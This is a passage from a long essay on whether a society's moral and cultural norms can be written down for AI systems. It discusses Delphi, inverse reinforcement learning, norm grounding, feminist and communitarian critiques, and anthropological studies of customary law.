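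Delphi agreed with the crowd 92.8% of the time on judgements from the Norm Bank that it had not seen in training. The language model GPT-3 reached 60.2% without examples in its prompt and 82.8% with them, and GPT-4 reached 79.5% without them. When Delphi was trained on only 0.1% of the training data, fewer than 2,000 judgements, it still reached 86.9%. This result looks similar to McDowell's observation about how little teaching people need before they can deal with new cases, although Delphi's underlying model had already processed an enormous amount of text.

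Delphi could also take context into account without anyone writing down the exceptions. It judged killing a bear to save a child acceptable and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 259 situations that added details to simple acts. Delphi's judgements always shifted in the same direction as people's, and 74.5% of the time the size of the shift matched too.

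These figures measure agreement with the group of people who supplied the judgements, who were mostly educated, white and American. The comparison also favours Delphi, because it was trained on judgements from the same collection as the test, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 had no such training. Both GPT models are old now, and Delphi is mainly of interest as evidence that a method can work.

Delphi's errors show where the method is weak. It misjudged mass genocide "for greater good", which the Norm Bank hardly covered, presumably because few people think to ask about it. Other errors came from prejudice. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi about 8,000 statements that people of some group have a human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, but about 6% of those about socioeconomic status, with poor and homeless people the worst affected. When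 the statements said that people *should* have the right, it rejected only 0.2% overall. So Delphi had partly learned to distinguish how people are treated from how they ought to be, but small changes in wording could make it confuse the two.

Delphi was also poor at judging the norms of other cultures. It labelled kissing someone on the cheek in greeting normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also labelled eating with the left hand normal in India, where people consider it unclean. A version for India would need to be trained on the judgements of Indians, and whoever recruited them would have to decide which Indians to ask. Training by example moves some of the choices that compilers of rules make into recruitment, where they are harder to see. Agreement with a crowd also doesn't settle whether anyone should take Delphi's answers as advice.

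### Inferring values from behaviour

The people who trained Delphi still had to state their judgements. Inverse reinforcement learning uses people's actions instead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function, which scores each situation, and the system learns to act so as to get a high total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes people's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. It can then use this function to choose its own actions, including in situations where it has nobody to copy.

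In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used the method to learn how generous two groups of people were. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, to play a version of the video game *Overcooked*. The player and a second cook, who was secretly a computer program, each made onion soup in their own half of a kitchen. The player's onions were close to the stove, while the other cook's were far away. The player could help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this took time and so lowered the player's score.

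In the first round, Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players gave away 0.14. In the second round the players swapped sides, and the program helped half of them. The players it helped gave away about twice as many onions in the third round as in the first, while the others gave away nearly the same number.

Oliveira and colleagues then derived a reward function for each group from records of the games. The function put a value on features of the situation, such as whether there were onions in the player's pot, whether there was one on the bridge and whether the other cook was holding one. Both groups' functions gave a high value to onions in the pot, which is the point of the game. The function for Latino players put a higher value on the two features connected with helping. To compare the results, the researchers used a ratio:

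sharing ratio = average reward per step while sharing an onion ÷ average reward per step while cooking

A higher ratio means the function favours sharing more strongly. The AI agent that learned from Latino players had a higher ratio than the one that learned from White players, and this remained true in six kitchens with different layouts. The researchers also tried the functions in a new task, in which an agent with a regular income could give money to a poorer one. The agent that learned from Latino players gave more often. But for this to work, the researchers had to specify by hand that "the other cook has an onion" was a case of "the other agent has the resource". They didn't test whether Latino and White people would differ in the same way when giving money.

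The experiment shows that a system can learn a difference in average behaviour between two groups and apply it to a related task. It is weaker evidence that the system learned anything about culture. The gap between the groups was 0.10 onions per soup, less than half the standard deviation within either group, so many White players must have been more generous than many Latino ones. Receiving help for one round doubled people's sharing, which suggests that generosity in the game depends a good deal on recent experience. The players also had no money at stake.

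A more basic problem is that nobody in this game could criticise a selfish cook. The agents learned how much people shared, which may differ from how much those people thought a cook should share. A better test of whether the method can learn norms would include people's reactions to one another. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded only behaviour, not beliefs or intentions, and that real decisions about helping are often less clear than whether to hand over an onion.

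### Combining rules with judgement

Few researchers who favour examples want to do without principles altogether. Jiang and colleagues point out that Rawls changed his mind about relying on people's judgements alone, because those judgements can reflect shared prejudices. In his later method, reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles to fit their judgements about cases, but also give up judgements that conflict with principles of justice.

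Jiang and colleagues took a first step by building a version of Delphi that uses written moral rules to correct the crowd's judgements without replacing them. It splits a situation such as "shooting a bear to save your child" into parts and rates the whole and each part separately. It then adds verdicts from ten rules, including one against killing, marks where the judgements contradict one another, and searches for the answer that leaves the least contradiction. In the genocide example, Delphi rates achieving a greater good as acceptable, but the rule against killing and several other judgements count against the act, and the final answer is negative.

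Written guidance can also rely mostly on judgement rather than rules, as Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its models does. Such guidance gives testers less to check than a list of rules would, because two different answers may both be reasonable.

Caputo suggests that AI developers could use principles and cases together, as lawyers already do. A judge with a new dispute begins with the rules in statutes and constitutions, then looks at how earlier courts applied them. Each decided case makes the rule more definite by showing what it meant for particular facts, and the judge's reasons help whoever decides the next one. Caputo draws on work at the University of Washington that proposes repositories of cases for aligning AI systems.

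The care home could attach decided cases to its rule about knocking. In one, the robot should have announced itself at a curtain, because the rule protects privacy. In another, it was right to go straight in when it heard someone fall. If the robot later finds a door ajar and a resident asleep inside, it can compare the situation with these cases and use the stated reasons to judge which similarities matter. A relative who disagrees with the outcome can challenge either the rule or the decision about the curtain.

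Adding decided cases to a rule deals with much of Hart's worry about the rule's edges, because people can settle an unclear case once and record the answer. Judgement is still needed. Caputo acknowledges that several rules may fit the same earlier cases, and says that judges then choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy. McDowell would say that several rules can fit any finite set of examples. But a system with both a rule and some cases has fewer ways to go wrong than a system with only one of them, provided that the cases are consistent and whoever decides them has the standing to do so.

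### What is lost when norms stay implicit

People learn much of their culture without being able to explain it, which is one reason to doubt that they can write it down. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh make this point about cultural knowledge in general in *Taming Cultural Fractals*, a commentary from AI Singapore. They borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who contrasted an involuntary eye twitch with a wink. The movements may look the same, but only someone who knows the culture understands what the wink means.

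Orlowski and colleagues recommend interviews, long-term observation and other research to make implicit knowledge explicit, in one limited setting at a time, such as Indonesian business culture. They don't conclude that AI systems should simply learn from more data, since a model can't recover the context that gives a wink its meaning if the data lack it. Their proposal is close to the first stage of codification, although they want rich descriptions rather than a list of rules. McDowell's argument also raises a difficulty for learning by example. He thinks people can apply what they learn from a few cases to new ones because they share a human nature and a way of life, and an AI system has neither. Delphi's results suggest that a great deal of human text can partly make up for this, but its errors about India and genocide suggest that it does so unreliably.

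Implicit norms also make faults harder to find and remove. Delphi's prejudice against poor people owning property was not a written rule that someone could spot and delete, so Jiang and colleagues needed thousands of test statements to discover it. To reduce it, they collected new judgements on questions that Delphi had got wrong in its public demonstration, which had received over four million queries, and retrained the model. The share of human-rights statements it rejected fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

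Oliveira and colleagues warn that a system that learns from a community will also learn its prejudices. They suggest filters to stop the system from learning or carrying out discriminatory or illegal behaviour. Somebody would have to specify what the filters block, and that specification would itself be a short set of written rules.

Their agents are easier to inspect than Delphi, because an engineer can look up the value the reward function assigns to an onion on the bridge. But this is possible only because the researchers chose a few meaningful features by hand, and the value is a number with no reason attached. The function also represents a group's behaviour as a whole. A Latino player who thought each cook should look after his own soup contributed to the result, but nobody examining the agent could find his view or learn how many others shared it.

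## The case for a standard outside the culture

Even if a code recorded exactly what the members of a society approve and disapprove of, and an AI system could apply it, critics could still ask whether anyone should follow it, because they think the society might be wrong.

### From "people here judge it wrong" to "it is wrong"

This step needs a further premise, and there are several candidates. One, a version of moral relativism, is that a society's approval makes an act right for its members. This would let a system take its prescriptions directly from the record. A weaker premise is that approval is evidence that an act is right, because people who have dealt with a kind of situation for generations have probably learned something about it. A third candidate appeals to consequences. Breaking a norm usually upsets somebody, and people shouldn't upset one another without a good reason.

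The two weaker premises are easier to accept, and either would give a visitor to Bangkok some reason to spare a colleague's feelings. But neither makes the written record of a culture's norms the final authority on what is right, because better evidence can outweigh majority opinion and following a norm can do more harm than breaking it.

Users can easily skip the premise. Delphi's makers did not intend its descriptive judgements as moral advice, but critics replied that people would treat them as instructions because a machine that answers moral questions has few other obvious uses. Later evidence supports the critics. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that users increasingly rely on language models for moral advice, and they cite work by Dillion and colleagues (2025) suggesting that people see such a model's moral expertise as comparable to an expert ethicist's.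 A disclaimer is unlikely to change how people use a system they trust that much.

### Learning norms from what people say

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a system that at least separates what people do from what they approve of. It learns from sentences such as "You should share with others" and "People often run in the park." For each behaviour, it can store an evaluation, such as "obligatory" or "impermissible", and a prevalence, from "continuously" to "never". It can therefore record that cheating is common and that people condemn it.

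The evaluation still comes from what people tell the system. To combine their statements, Olson and Forbus use Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical method that can represent ignorance as well as belief. For each possible answer, the system computes an interval. The lower end measures the evidence that directly supports the answer, and the upper end measures the evidence that doesn't contradict it. An interval of [0, 1] means complete ignorance, and [1, 1] means certainty.

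To take an invented case, suppose each teacher's statement gives a weight of 0.8 to "hitting people is impermissible" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. If *n* teachers agree, the lower end of the interval is:

belief = 1 − 0.2ⁿ

This comes to 0.96 for two teachers and 0.992 for three. But three teachers who called hitting people obligatory would produce the same 0.992 belief in that norm. The calculation measures how much testimony there is and how well it agrees, regardless of whether the norm is good.

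### The argument from luck

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, made this a general criticism of systems that learn their norms only from people, including Delphi and the system he had built with Forbus. His main example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users it talked to. Within 15 hours it had both called feminism a "cult" and said it loved feminism. Microsoft withdrew it the day it came out.

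Olson argues that the moral beliefs of such a system depend entirely on its training data. Training it on the opposite data would have produced the opposite beliefs, so when its beliefs are true, they are true by what philosophers call epistemic luck.

Developers choose the data, and a careful choice isn't luck, but they rely on a standard of their own to recognise good data, and the system itself still lacks one. Olson also doubts that carefully chosen data would be enough, because later training can override what a system learned earlier. A machine can quickly process millions of misleading examples that would take a person years or lifetimes to go through.

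His argument also applies to written moral codes. A system with a code that only its developers could edit would have an advantage over Tay, because Twitter users couldn't talk it out of that code. But if the code accurately recorded the norms of a slaveholding society, the system would have no basis for rejecting slavery.

Olson wants systems to keep learning norms from people, but also to have a small set of moral axioms, such as the worth of a human being, that don't depend on what people tell them. The system would try to justify each learned norm by connecting it to an axiom or to another norm it had already justified. He calls this the norm grounding problem. The rule against hitting your brother with a bat is easy to ground, because hitting people harms them and harming them is contrary to their worth. The rule about wearing a suit to a meeting has no such connection, so it remains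 a convention. Some conventions, such as driving on the right, can become moral norms because people have moral reasons to coordinate.

A Twitter user told Tay that people should hate Jews. A system with axioms could have kept that statement as descriptive evidence of what some people think while rejecting it as a prescription for what anyone should do.

To test for this ability, Olson adapts a questionnaire that psychologists have used to study moral development. They ask people whether an act is acceptable and why, and whether it would be acceptable if an authority allowed it or if it happened in another place or time. Even young children seem to treat moral rules as less dependent on authority than conventions are. In Olson's version, developers train a system on ordinary judgements and then on the same judgements reversed, along with false exceptions such as "you can harm others in a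 coffeeshop". The system passes if its answers change about conventions but not about moral norms. Olson proposes the test without reporting results for any system.

The Thai norm against criticising colleagues would be an awkward test item. Arif and colleagues include a false opposite in their record, "People generally give direct criticism to others", so a tester could easily reverse the norm, but it isn't clear whether the system's answer should change. If everyone in the office spoke bluntly, a blunt remark might not shame anybody, and there would be less reason to avoid one. The rule against humiliating a colleague should stay the same. The norm therefore seems to combine a moral principle, which could hold outside Thailand too, with a local fact about what people find humiliating. Testers would need to separate these two parts in many of a code's norms before they could apply Olson's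 test fairly.

### Who chooses the basic norms

Olson acknowledges that somebody has to encode the axioms. One could object that the system then accepts them only "because God says we should", with the programmers in the role of God. He replies that the axioms should be abstract enough to depend less on any particular society, but he says the objection needs more thought.

Abstract axioms leave a lot undecided. Kierans and colleagues point out that people can agree harm matters and still disagree about what to do. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means regardless of the total, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do. In the Thai office, open criticism might harm the colleague, while a hint that he misses might harm whoever relies on his plan. An axiom against harm applies to both options, so somebody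 has to interpret it before it can guide the choice.

Olson's proposed source of axioms, norms that humans collectively agree on, is also a problem. One starting point he suggests is Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that identifies concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority across cultures. But as Kierans and colleagues stress, the theory describes what people care about. Even universal agreement would only show what everyone judges wrong, and a system would need a further premise to conclude that it is wrong. Agreement among many societies may be better evidence than agreement within one, but societies can share prejudices, as many have in treating women as inferior to men.

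### Reformers, overlapping groups and power

Relativists have notorious difficulty explaining how people can criticise the group whose norms are supposed to bind them. *Integrity and Moral Relativism* develops a moderate relativism intended to answer this difficulty. If a society's approval makes an act right, a reformer who opposes a widely accepted practice is mistaken by definition, and she becomes right once she persuades enough people, even though the practice has not changed. A code that its users treat as final has the same effect. Frequent revision would help the code catch up with opinion sooner, but compilers who only record opinion still cannot include the reformer's view as the society's norm until she has persuaded enough people.

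*Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, a 2001 talk by the political theorist Susan Moller Okin, discusses an Indian case in which a successful lawyer divorced his wife after 40 years of marriage and five children. She was 73, and the Muslim divorce law that applied to them required him to support her for only a short time. India's Supreme Court ordered him to support her under a different law, which prohibited leaving someone to become a vagrant. Many Muslims were outraged that the court had presumed to interpret their law, and in 1986 the government passed an act that, on Okin's account, overturned the judgement.

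If the husband had asked an AI system whether he ought to support his former wife, it would have had to choose which group's norms to apply. The couple belonged to a religious community and also to a country whose highest court had taken a different view. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), Moody-Adams argues that such situations are normal. Cultures borrow from one another and contain contradictions, so she thinks any attempt to confine moral judgements to a single culture will fail. Her larger aim is to defend moral objectivity, but someone who rejects that conclusion can still accept her description of cultures. An instruction to "follow the norms of the user's culture" doesn't specify which norms to apply when a user has several cultures.

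The recorded norm may also be the one powerful people in the culture hold. Okin says that anyone who claims rights for a cultural group must make sure its women are heard, not only its elders or its men. She also argues that governments accept appeals to culture more readily when women's equality is at stake. Several countries, including India, Jordan and Israel, objected to the clause in a United Nations convention that gives men and women the same rights in marriage, and most such objections had cultural or religious grounds. According to Okin, no country made similar reservations to the 1965 convention on racial discrimination.

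Consulting women may not be enough. Parekh's *Varied Moral World* summarises Okin as holding that sexist cultures condition women to take a low view of themselves and to rationalise their position. If so, even a survey with equal numbers of men and women could record approval that the inequality had produced. This is a real problem for compilers, but the argument is risky because an outsider could use it to dismiss any answer she dislikes.

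Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, also worries that Okin's suggestion to include "non-co-opted" younger women in negotiations about group rights resembles divide and rule. He adds that liberalism is not so foreign to many post-colonial peoples, and if he is right, the standard Okin applies to some cultures is already partly theirs.

### Criticism from within

The political philosopher Michael Walzer (1985) makes a general reply along these lines in *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, denying that critics have to stand outside their society. Most of the critics he has in mind, such as Gandhi in India and Orwell in Britain, appealed to principles that their fellow members already held. Walzer thinks such principles are always available, because people want to justify their conduct to one another and rulers have to claim that they serve everyone. The French revolutionaries, for example,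 mainly understood equality as equality before the law and careers open to talent, but later radicals insisted on a broader meaning of the word and used it to condemn capitalism.

An example in Okin's talk fits Walzer's account. Jewish husbands could have several wives and divorce them without their consent until about a thousand years ago, when a Talmudic scholar reinterpreted the law to forbid both. The example also shows how slow criticism from within can be. When Okin spoke in 2001, a Jewish wife in Israel still couldn't remarry under Orthodox law unless her husband agreed to give her a bill of divorce.

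Walzer's argument is a good answer to the claim that a culture's own standards make its reformers wrong by definition, but it doesn't help a code compiled from opinion surveys. On his view, a moral culture includes the principles people invoke and the stories they tell, as well as what they do. The best interpretation of it isn't the sum of everyone's opinions, just as the best reading of a poem isn't a summary of its readers' responses. An interpretation may challenge received opinion, but the culture's members have to be able to recognise themselves in it.

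A list of approved and disapproved acts would leave out much of what a critic like this needs. Compilers could keep more of it by recording a society's ideals and the reasons people give for their norms. For example, the Thai norm about criticism goes with an ideal of consideration for others. Someone in the office could use that ideal to argue that letting a colleague take a faulty plan to a client is less considerate than embarrassing him slightly beforehand.

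Walzer also accepts a limited standard that applies everywhere. Virtually every society prohibits murder, deception, betrayal and gross cruelty, and he calls these prohibitions a minimal code. Outsiders can also use it to criticize a society. He thinks the Spanish may have been right to oppose Aztec human sacrifice as "against nature", although their criticism seems to have served largely to justify conquest. But nobody could deduce a whole way of life from this code, including how to give feedback in an office, because societies have to work out for themselves even what counts as murder.

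### Reporting, advising and prescribing

Supporters of codification don't have to be relativists. They also don't have to fear relativism, if Geertz is right in *Anti Anti-Relativism* that it doesn't lead to nihilism or the other consequences people fear. They can answer the critics by limiting what a system does with the norms in a code.

The most cautious option is for the system only to report a culture's norms. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a paper on generating cultural norms for language models to use as context, includes training instructions for the model to describe the relevant norms "without judging the person or deciding what they should do". In the case of the colleague with the faulty plan, a system might answer: "People in Thailand generally avoid directly criticising others, and open criticism can make someone lose face." This answer makes only factual claims, which research could confirm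 or refute.

But the question in the record was what a person should do. A user who gets a report will probably supply the missing premise and take the report as advice. What the system leaves out can also influence her. One *NORMCRAFT* instruction limits the answer to the most relevant norm. A system that reported the norm about criticism, but not the Thai expectation that people of higher status open difficult conversations in business, might encourage a junior employee to raise the errors when she would do better to wait. Reporting is also not enough for a care robot outside a bedroom, which has to go in or stay out.

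The system could instead give conditional advice, such as "To act as is expected here, mention the errors to your colleague indirectly." This tells the user what the norm is and how to comply with it, without claiming that anyone ought to comply. A newcomer who wants to fit in can use the advice, and a manager who cares more about the project can see that it serves a different aim. This seems the best default for etiquette and for much of business life.

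Conditional advice works badly when the norm is harmful. If the lawyer in Okin's case had asked an AI system what his community expected of him, it might truthfully have said, "To act as is expected here, support her for a few months." That answer wouldn't have endorsed the norm, but it would still have helped him leave a 73-year-old woman without an income. Developers therefore need some standard for when a system should add a warning or refuse to help, and they can't get it from the harmful norm itself.

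A third option is for the system to prescribe local norms except where they violate human rights, much as IEEE lets human rights limit the norms that designers may use. The system would tell the user, "You should mention the errors indirectly." This advice relies on the premise that people ought to follow local norms unless doing so violates someone's rights. The premise is more modest than relativism, but a user can still reject it, as might a Thai engineer who thinks deference is ruining her firm's projects.

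In an ordinary office, the floor would make no difference to the advice, because indirect feedback doesn't violate anyone's rights. The floor could matter if the plan were for a scaffold and the errors could kill someone. The system would then have to tell the user that she must make sure her colleague understands the errors, even if this embarrasses him.

Using human rights as a minimum standard again raises the question of who chooses the basic norms. The human rights documents have a better claim to authority than axioms chosen by a programmer, because governments negotiated them. But the documents have gaps. In Okin's view, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 reads like a text about men to which somebody added women. It sets out rights against states, although the people who attack women are often their husbands, boyfriends or fathers. It also protects the honour of the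 family, which some families use to justify punishing or even killing daughters.

Governments went further at a 1995 conference in Beijing, where they affirmed that states must protect all human rights whatever their cultural systems. But the objections to equal rights in marriage show that governments did not fully agree, and a developer would have to decide whether the floor includes a right that the user's government has declined to accept. If it does, the system goes against that government's position, and if it doesn't, the floor fails to protect women on the kind of question for which Okin thinks they need it.

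### What moral evaluations measure

Developers would need to test whether a system can apply moral standards to cases, and Kierans and colleagues argue that existing evaluations mostly measure something else. They distinguish a "moral value problem" from a "moral norm problem". By "norm" they mean a principle from a moral theory such as utilitarianism, and not a community's norm. They define the two problems as follows:

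- **Value problem:** for a moral question *q*, predict P(*j* | *q*, π), the distribution of judgements *j* that a population π would give.
- **Norm problem:** for a question *q* and a moral theory *T*, give a judgement *j* and a justification *r* that validly derives *j* from the principles of *T* and the morally relevant features of *q*.

A system could solve either problem without the other. It might correctly predict that 70% of Thai office workers would want the errors raised indirectly, yet be unable to give a valid argument for doing so. Or it might give a valid utilitarian argument that one should interrupt the presentation, but be wrong about what nearly everyone in the office would think.

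Kierans and colleagues want evaluations to share a vocabulary for norms, assess the model's reasoning, and check whether it identifies the morally relevant features of a situation. None of the nine evaluations they compare meets all their requirements. They criticise the LLM Ethics Benchmark by Jiao and colleagues (2025) for claiming to measure how well models apply principles while scoring the models with Moral Foundations Theory. A high score shows which concerns a model treats as important, but not whether it can work out what to do about them. Nunes and colleagues (2024) had already found that the models they tested answered consistently within each of two moral questionnaires, but endorsed values in the abstract that conflicted with their judgements of concrete violations.

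Evaluations that examine reasoning also have problems. MoReBench, for example, adjusts its scores for length so that models don't gain by being wordy. According to Kierans and colleagues, this adjustment can favour short answers that satisfy the scoring criteria but reveal little of the reasoning. They propose that experts in several ethical traditions build shared datasets linking theories to principles and cases, and that evaluators score a model's reasoning separately from its conclusion.

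This is a position paper with no new experiment, and its nine examples can't establish what the whole field does. But its main point is sound, because agreement with a population's judgements is evidence only that those judgements have been described accurately. The proposed tests would have a similar limit, since a valid derivation from utilitarianism shows what utilitarianism implies, but someone still has to decide whether to accept it.

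People compiling a code could use the same scheme, replacing the theory *T* with their code. For the Thai norm, a tester would check whether the system considered who else was in the room, who outranked whom and how dangerous the errors were before it gave advice. People who know Thai offices would first have to agree which of these features matter to the norm.

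## Whether a society's norms can be gathered into one list

People were writing down the norms of particular societies long before anyone wanted to give them to AI systems. Much of this work concerned customary law, the rules a community develops through its own practice. The collectors included anthropologists, priests and colonial officials, and their results show what can go wrong in the first two steps of codification, collecting norms and standardising them. Newer collections come from international surveys and from AI researchers, who have also tested whether a language model could produce such a list by itself.

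### Asking, watching and studying disputes

The lawyer Karl Llewellyn and the anthropologist E. Adamson Hoebel studied the law of the Cheyenne, a Native American people, in *The Cheyenne Way* (1941). *E. Adamson Hoebel and the Anthropology of Law* (Pospisil, 1973) describes the three ways they identified to study a society's law. A researcher can ask people what their rules are, generalise from what they see people do, or work out the principles from how people settle disputes.

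Llewellyn and Hoebel relied mainly on disputes, because a dispute shows what a community insists on when somebody objects. Some societies, including the Comanche, have no explicit abstract rules, and a stated rule may be one that nobody enforces. Observing behavior has limits too, since what people regularly do need not be a norm. Llewellyn and Hoebel still thought that a collector needs stated rules, observed behavior and disputes to understand any one of them.

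Holleman (1973), in *Trouble-Cases and Trouble-Less Cases in the Study of Customary Law*, tells a story in which the three routes lead to different norms. As a student in Zululand in 1938, he was drinking beer with a headman and several other men when a young wife came to pen a goat she had bought with money from the clay pots she made. Holleman asked the men whose goat it was. They said it was hers, but when he questioned them further, they agreed that her husband was the real owner and could sell it without asking her. They confirmed with some solemnity that this was the law of the Zulu.

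Holleman then asked for an example of a man who had done this. The men said there were none, and that anyone who did it would be like a rogue stealing from his wife. The headman patiently explained that they had told him the truth about the law, but that a man who wants to live in peace with his wife discusses such matters with her.

Later, Holleman came across a real dispute. A husband had sold some of his wife's chickens against her wishes and spent most of the money on a shirt, and she wanted the money back. The headman decided that the underlying problem was that both had failed in their duty to maintain good relations, so he scolded them and sent them home. He neither affirmed nor denied the husband's right to sell.

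A compiler who asked people for the rule would write "A husband may sell his wife's property without consulting her." One who watched what husbands did would write that they consult their wives first, and one who studied the dispute might write that spouses must treat each other with consideration. Good evidence supports all three entries. But an AI assistant that had only the stated rule would give a Zulu husband bad advice, and one that had only the principle about consideration could give him little guidance about chickens. Holleman also asked only men about the goat, although its owner had been a few yards away.

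Pospisil tried to measure how far stated rules and actual decisions diverge. Working among the Kapauku, a Papuan people, he wrote down about 120 abstract rules with the help of informants and compared them with the outcomes of disputes. Holleman reports that the outcome departed from the rule in more than half the cases, yet people overwhelmingly accepted the headman's decision as just. Pospisil concluded that the decisions were the real law and discarded stated rules that no decision confirmed.

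Holleman thinks this was an unfair test of the rules because each one covered a single interest or action, and many also named a specific penalty, whereas a real quarrel usually raises several issues at once. He may be right, but his explanation gives no more reason than Pospisil's to rely on a code. A system that applied the 120 rules one at a time would have disagreed in most cases with the headman and with nearly everyone who accepted his decisions.

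A list drawn only from disputes would have large gaps. Among the Shona of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, Holleman found plenty of quarrels about bridewealth (the payments a groom's family makes) but hardly any about which relatives a person may marry, because those rules were strict and people rarely broke them. Few people fought over land either, since it was fairly plentiful, yet there was little confusion about who had a right to what. Holleman had to learn these norms from ordinary transactions and by asking about invented disputes. Invented disputes didn't work when they went beyond people's experience. Nobody he asked had ever used an irrigation channel, so they could only guess who would have a right to its water. Residents of a care home might have the same difficulty if asked how a robot should behave before they had encountered one.

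The Thai norm against criticising colleagues would be especially easy to miss in a study of disputes, because people who follow it avoid disputes.

### Norms as material for argument

In *Rules and Processes*, Comaroff and Roberts (1981) argue, against some other anthropologists, that the Tswana of southern Africa do not have anything close to a legal code. They draw on fieldwork and court records from two Tswana chiefdoms. The Tswana call their norms *mekgwa le melao*, a phrase that covers good manners, inheritance rules, chiefs' decrees and broad ideals such as harmony among relatives. Most Tswana see no point in sorting these norms, and one man told the researchers that they come from many places but that this does not matter today. Someone compiling a moral code would therefore have to impose a distinction between morality and manners that the Tswana hardly use.

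People draw on this stock of norms to argue. In a 1969 case, a chief at Mafikeng heard a complaint against a headman who had asked for a gift in return for allocating land. No one had stated a rule about this. The headman pointed out that headmen may expect tribute from their people. The complainant replied that every citizen has a right to enough land, and accused the headman of trying to sell land. The chief agreed with the complainant and fined the headman. If someone had compiled a complete list of Tswana norms the day before, it would have contained the general norms on both sides but nothing about gifts for land.

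Vagueness is sometimes part of how a norm works. Among the Tswana, when a man dies leaving young children, his brother looks after their property until the eldest son is grown. The son soon argues that he is old enough to take over, and his uncle often disagrees. Both can make a case because the Tswana draw no sharp line between youth and adulthood. Someone compiling the norms would be tempted to write in an age, such as 21, so that an AI system could apply this one. That would decide these disputes in advance, and the written norm would no longer record what the Tswana think.

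A compiler could also change norms that only seem to contradict each other. The Kgatla, one of the two groups in the study, hold that a man should distribute most of his property while he is alive. They also hold that his eldest son must inherit the larger part of whatever is left, so that he can look after the family. But if the father has followed the first norm, the son's part may be two or three cattle, too few to support anyone. Comaroff and Roberts found that to the Kgatla, "look after" here means taking responsibility for keeping the family united, and the cattle are a token of the son's position. The researchers worked this out from the way people argued about actual inheritances. No informant explained it in the abstract.

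*Principles of Tswana Customary Law*, a response to the book, notes that these findings may not hold for other Tswana groups. Comaroff and Roberts also allow for a small core of non-negotiable norms. They report that people decide how much any other norm matters only in a particular situation, by weighing it against the other norms that somebody invokes. A code could still list these norms as arguments that people recognise. A system with this list could usefully tell the nephew what he and his uncle are each likely to say, but not who ought to win.

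### What writing did to customary law

The Kanun is the customary law of the Albanian tribes. Elders passed it on orally for at least five centuries, and different regions had their own versions. The best-known text is named after Lekë Dukagjini, a medieval prince from the north. Shtjefën Gjeçovi, a Franciscan priest, wrote it down. A periodical published part of it in 1913, and the full text appeared in 1933, after his death. Researchers have often treated Gjeçovi's text as the only Kanun, although other collectors have published versions from elsewhere, including those named after Skanderbeg and the southern region of Labëria.

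The regional differences could matter a great deal. In Labëria, councils of elders had been limiting blood feuds since the 18th century, which someone who took the northern text as the norms of all Albanians would not know. The Kanun also kept changing as long as elders applied it, whereas a printed text stays the same. The communist government later abolished customary practices by law, and some returned in the 1990s as state institutions collapsed. After an interruption that long, a book can easily become the authority on customs that elders used to adapt.

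In southern Africa, officials used written custom to govern. Theophilus Shepstone, who ran "native affairs" in the British colony of Natal until 1877, combined African customs with British legal procedure. The Natal Code of 1878 subordinated women to men and children to the head of the family, and made the eldest son the heir. When the Cape Colony's government investigated African customs in 1880 with the aim of codifying the law, it did not use Africans as sources.

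Later collectors took more care, but their books served similar purposes. Isaac Schapera compiled *A Handbook of Tswana Law and Custom* (1938) partly as a guide for colonial magistrates. Holleman considered it probably the best work of its kind on Africa. Comaroff and Roberts object that Schapera arranged the rules under headings much like those of Western law, and implied throughout that Tswana courts decided disputes by applying them as a code. If they are right, a magistrate who looked up a rule and applied it was not deciding the case as a Tswana court would have.

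A code in force can also affect what people later report as their custom. Zululand became part of Natal in 1897. The men who told Holleman in 1938 that a husband owns his wife's goat may have been describing an old Zulu norm or repeating what colonial courts had taught them. An AI system that many people consulted about their own culture could have the same effect, and a later survey would then seem to confirm the code.

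South African lawyers now distinguish official customary law, the version in statutes, textbooks and court precedents, from living customary law, the norms a community currently follows. This distinction decided a dispute over who should lead the Valoyi community in Limpopo. The position of *hosi*, or chief, had traditionally passed to the eldest son. The community chose a woman, Ms Shilubana, citing the constitution's guarantee of equality between the sexes. Mr Nwamitwa, the previous chief's eldest son, challenged the choice and won in two courts. The Constitutional Court unanimously overturned both decisions. It held that customary law develops with a community's practice, and it abandoned an earlier test based on long-standing tradition.

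An AI system with a code compiled from past practice would have given the answer that the court rejected. The court's approach is harder for compilers to follow, because they have to find out what a community accepts now, and its members may give competing accounts, a difficulty the court acknowledged in another case. But reformers can at least see a written rule and challenge it, as supporters of codification would expect. The same court held in *Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha* that the customary rule of male inheritance was unconstitutional.

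### Ninety societies and 150 scenarios

A survey can reach far more people than an anthropologist or a priest can, with the same questions for everyone. The largest on everyday behaviour is the Global Study of Everyday Norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) describes the survey's design and uses it to test language models. The survey ran from July 2023 to May 2024, with 25,422 participants in 90 societies and questionnaires in 41 translations. It combined 15 behaviours, such as talking, flirting and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios. Participants rated how appropriate each behaviour was on a six-point scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

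This design improves on asking a few headmen because it measures approval instead of behaviour, ties each judgement to a context, and produces a degree of approval that a later survey can check. For some scenarios, participants also said what someone who disapproved would see as the main problem, for instance that the behaviour was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. These answers would help someone compiling a list of norms to separate a breach of manners from something worse.

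The survey's coverage is narrow. Its 150 scenarios include nothing about caring for parents or telling a patient the truth, and a scenario such as flirting at work does not specify who outranks whom. Adding three levels of relative rank and two of familiarity would turn the 150 scenarios into 900. The survey already has a median of only 54 ratings per scenario per society, and some scenarios have only one rating in some societies.

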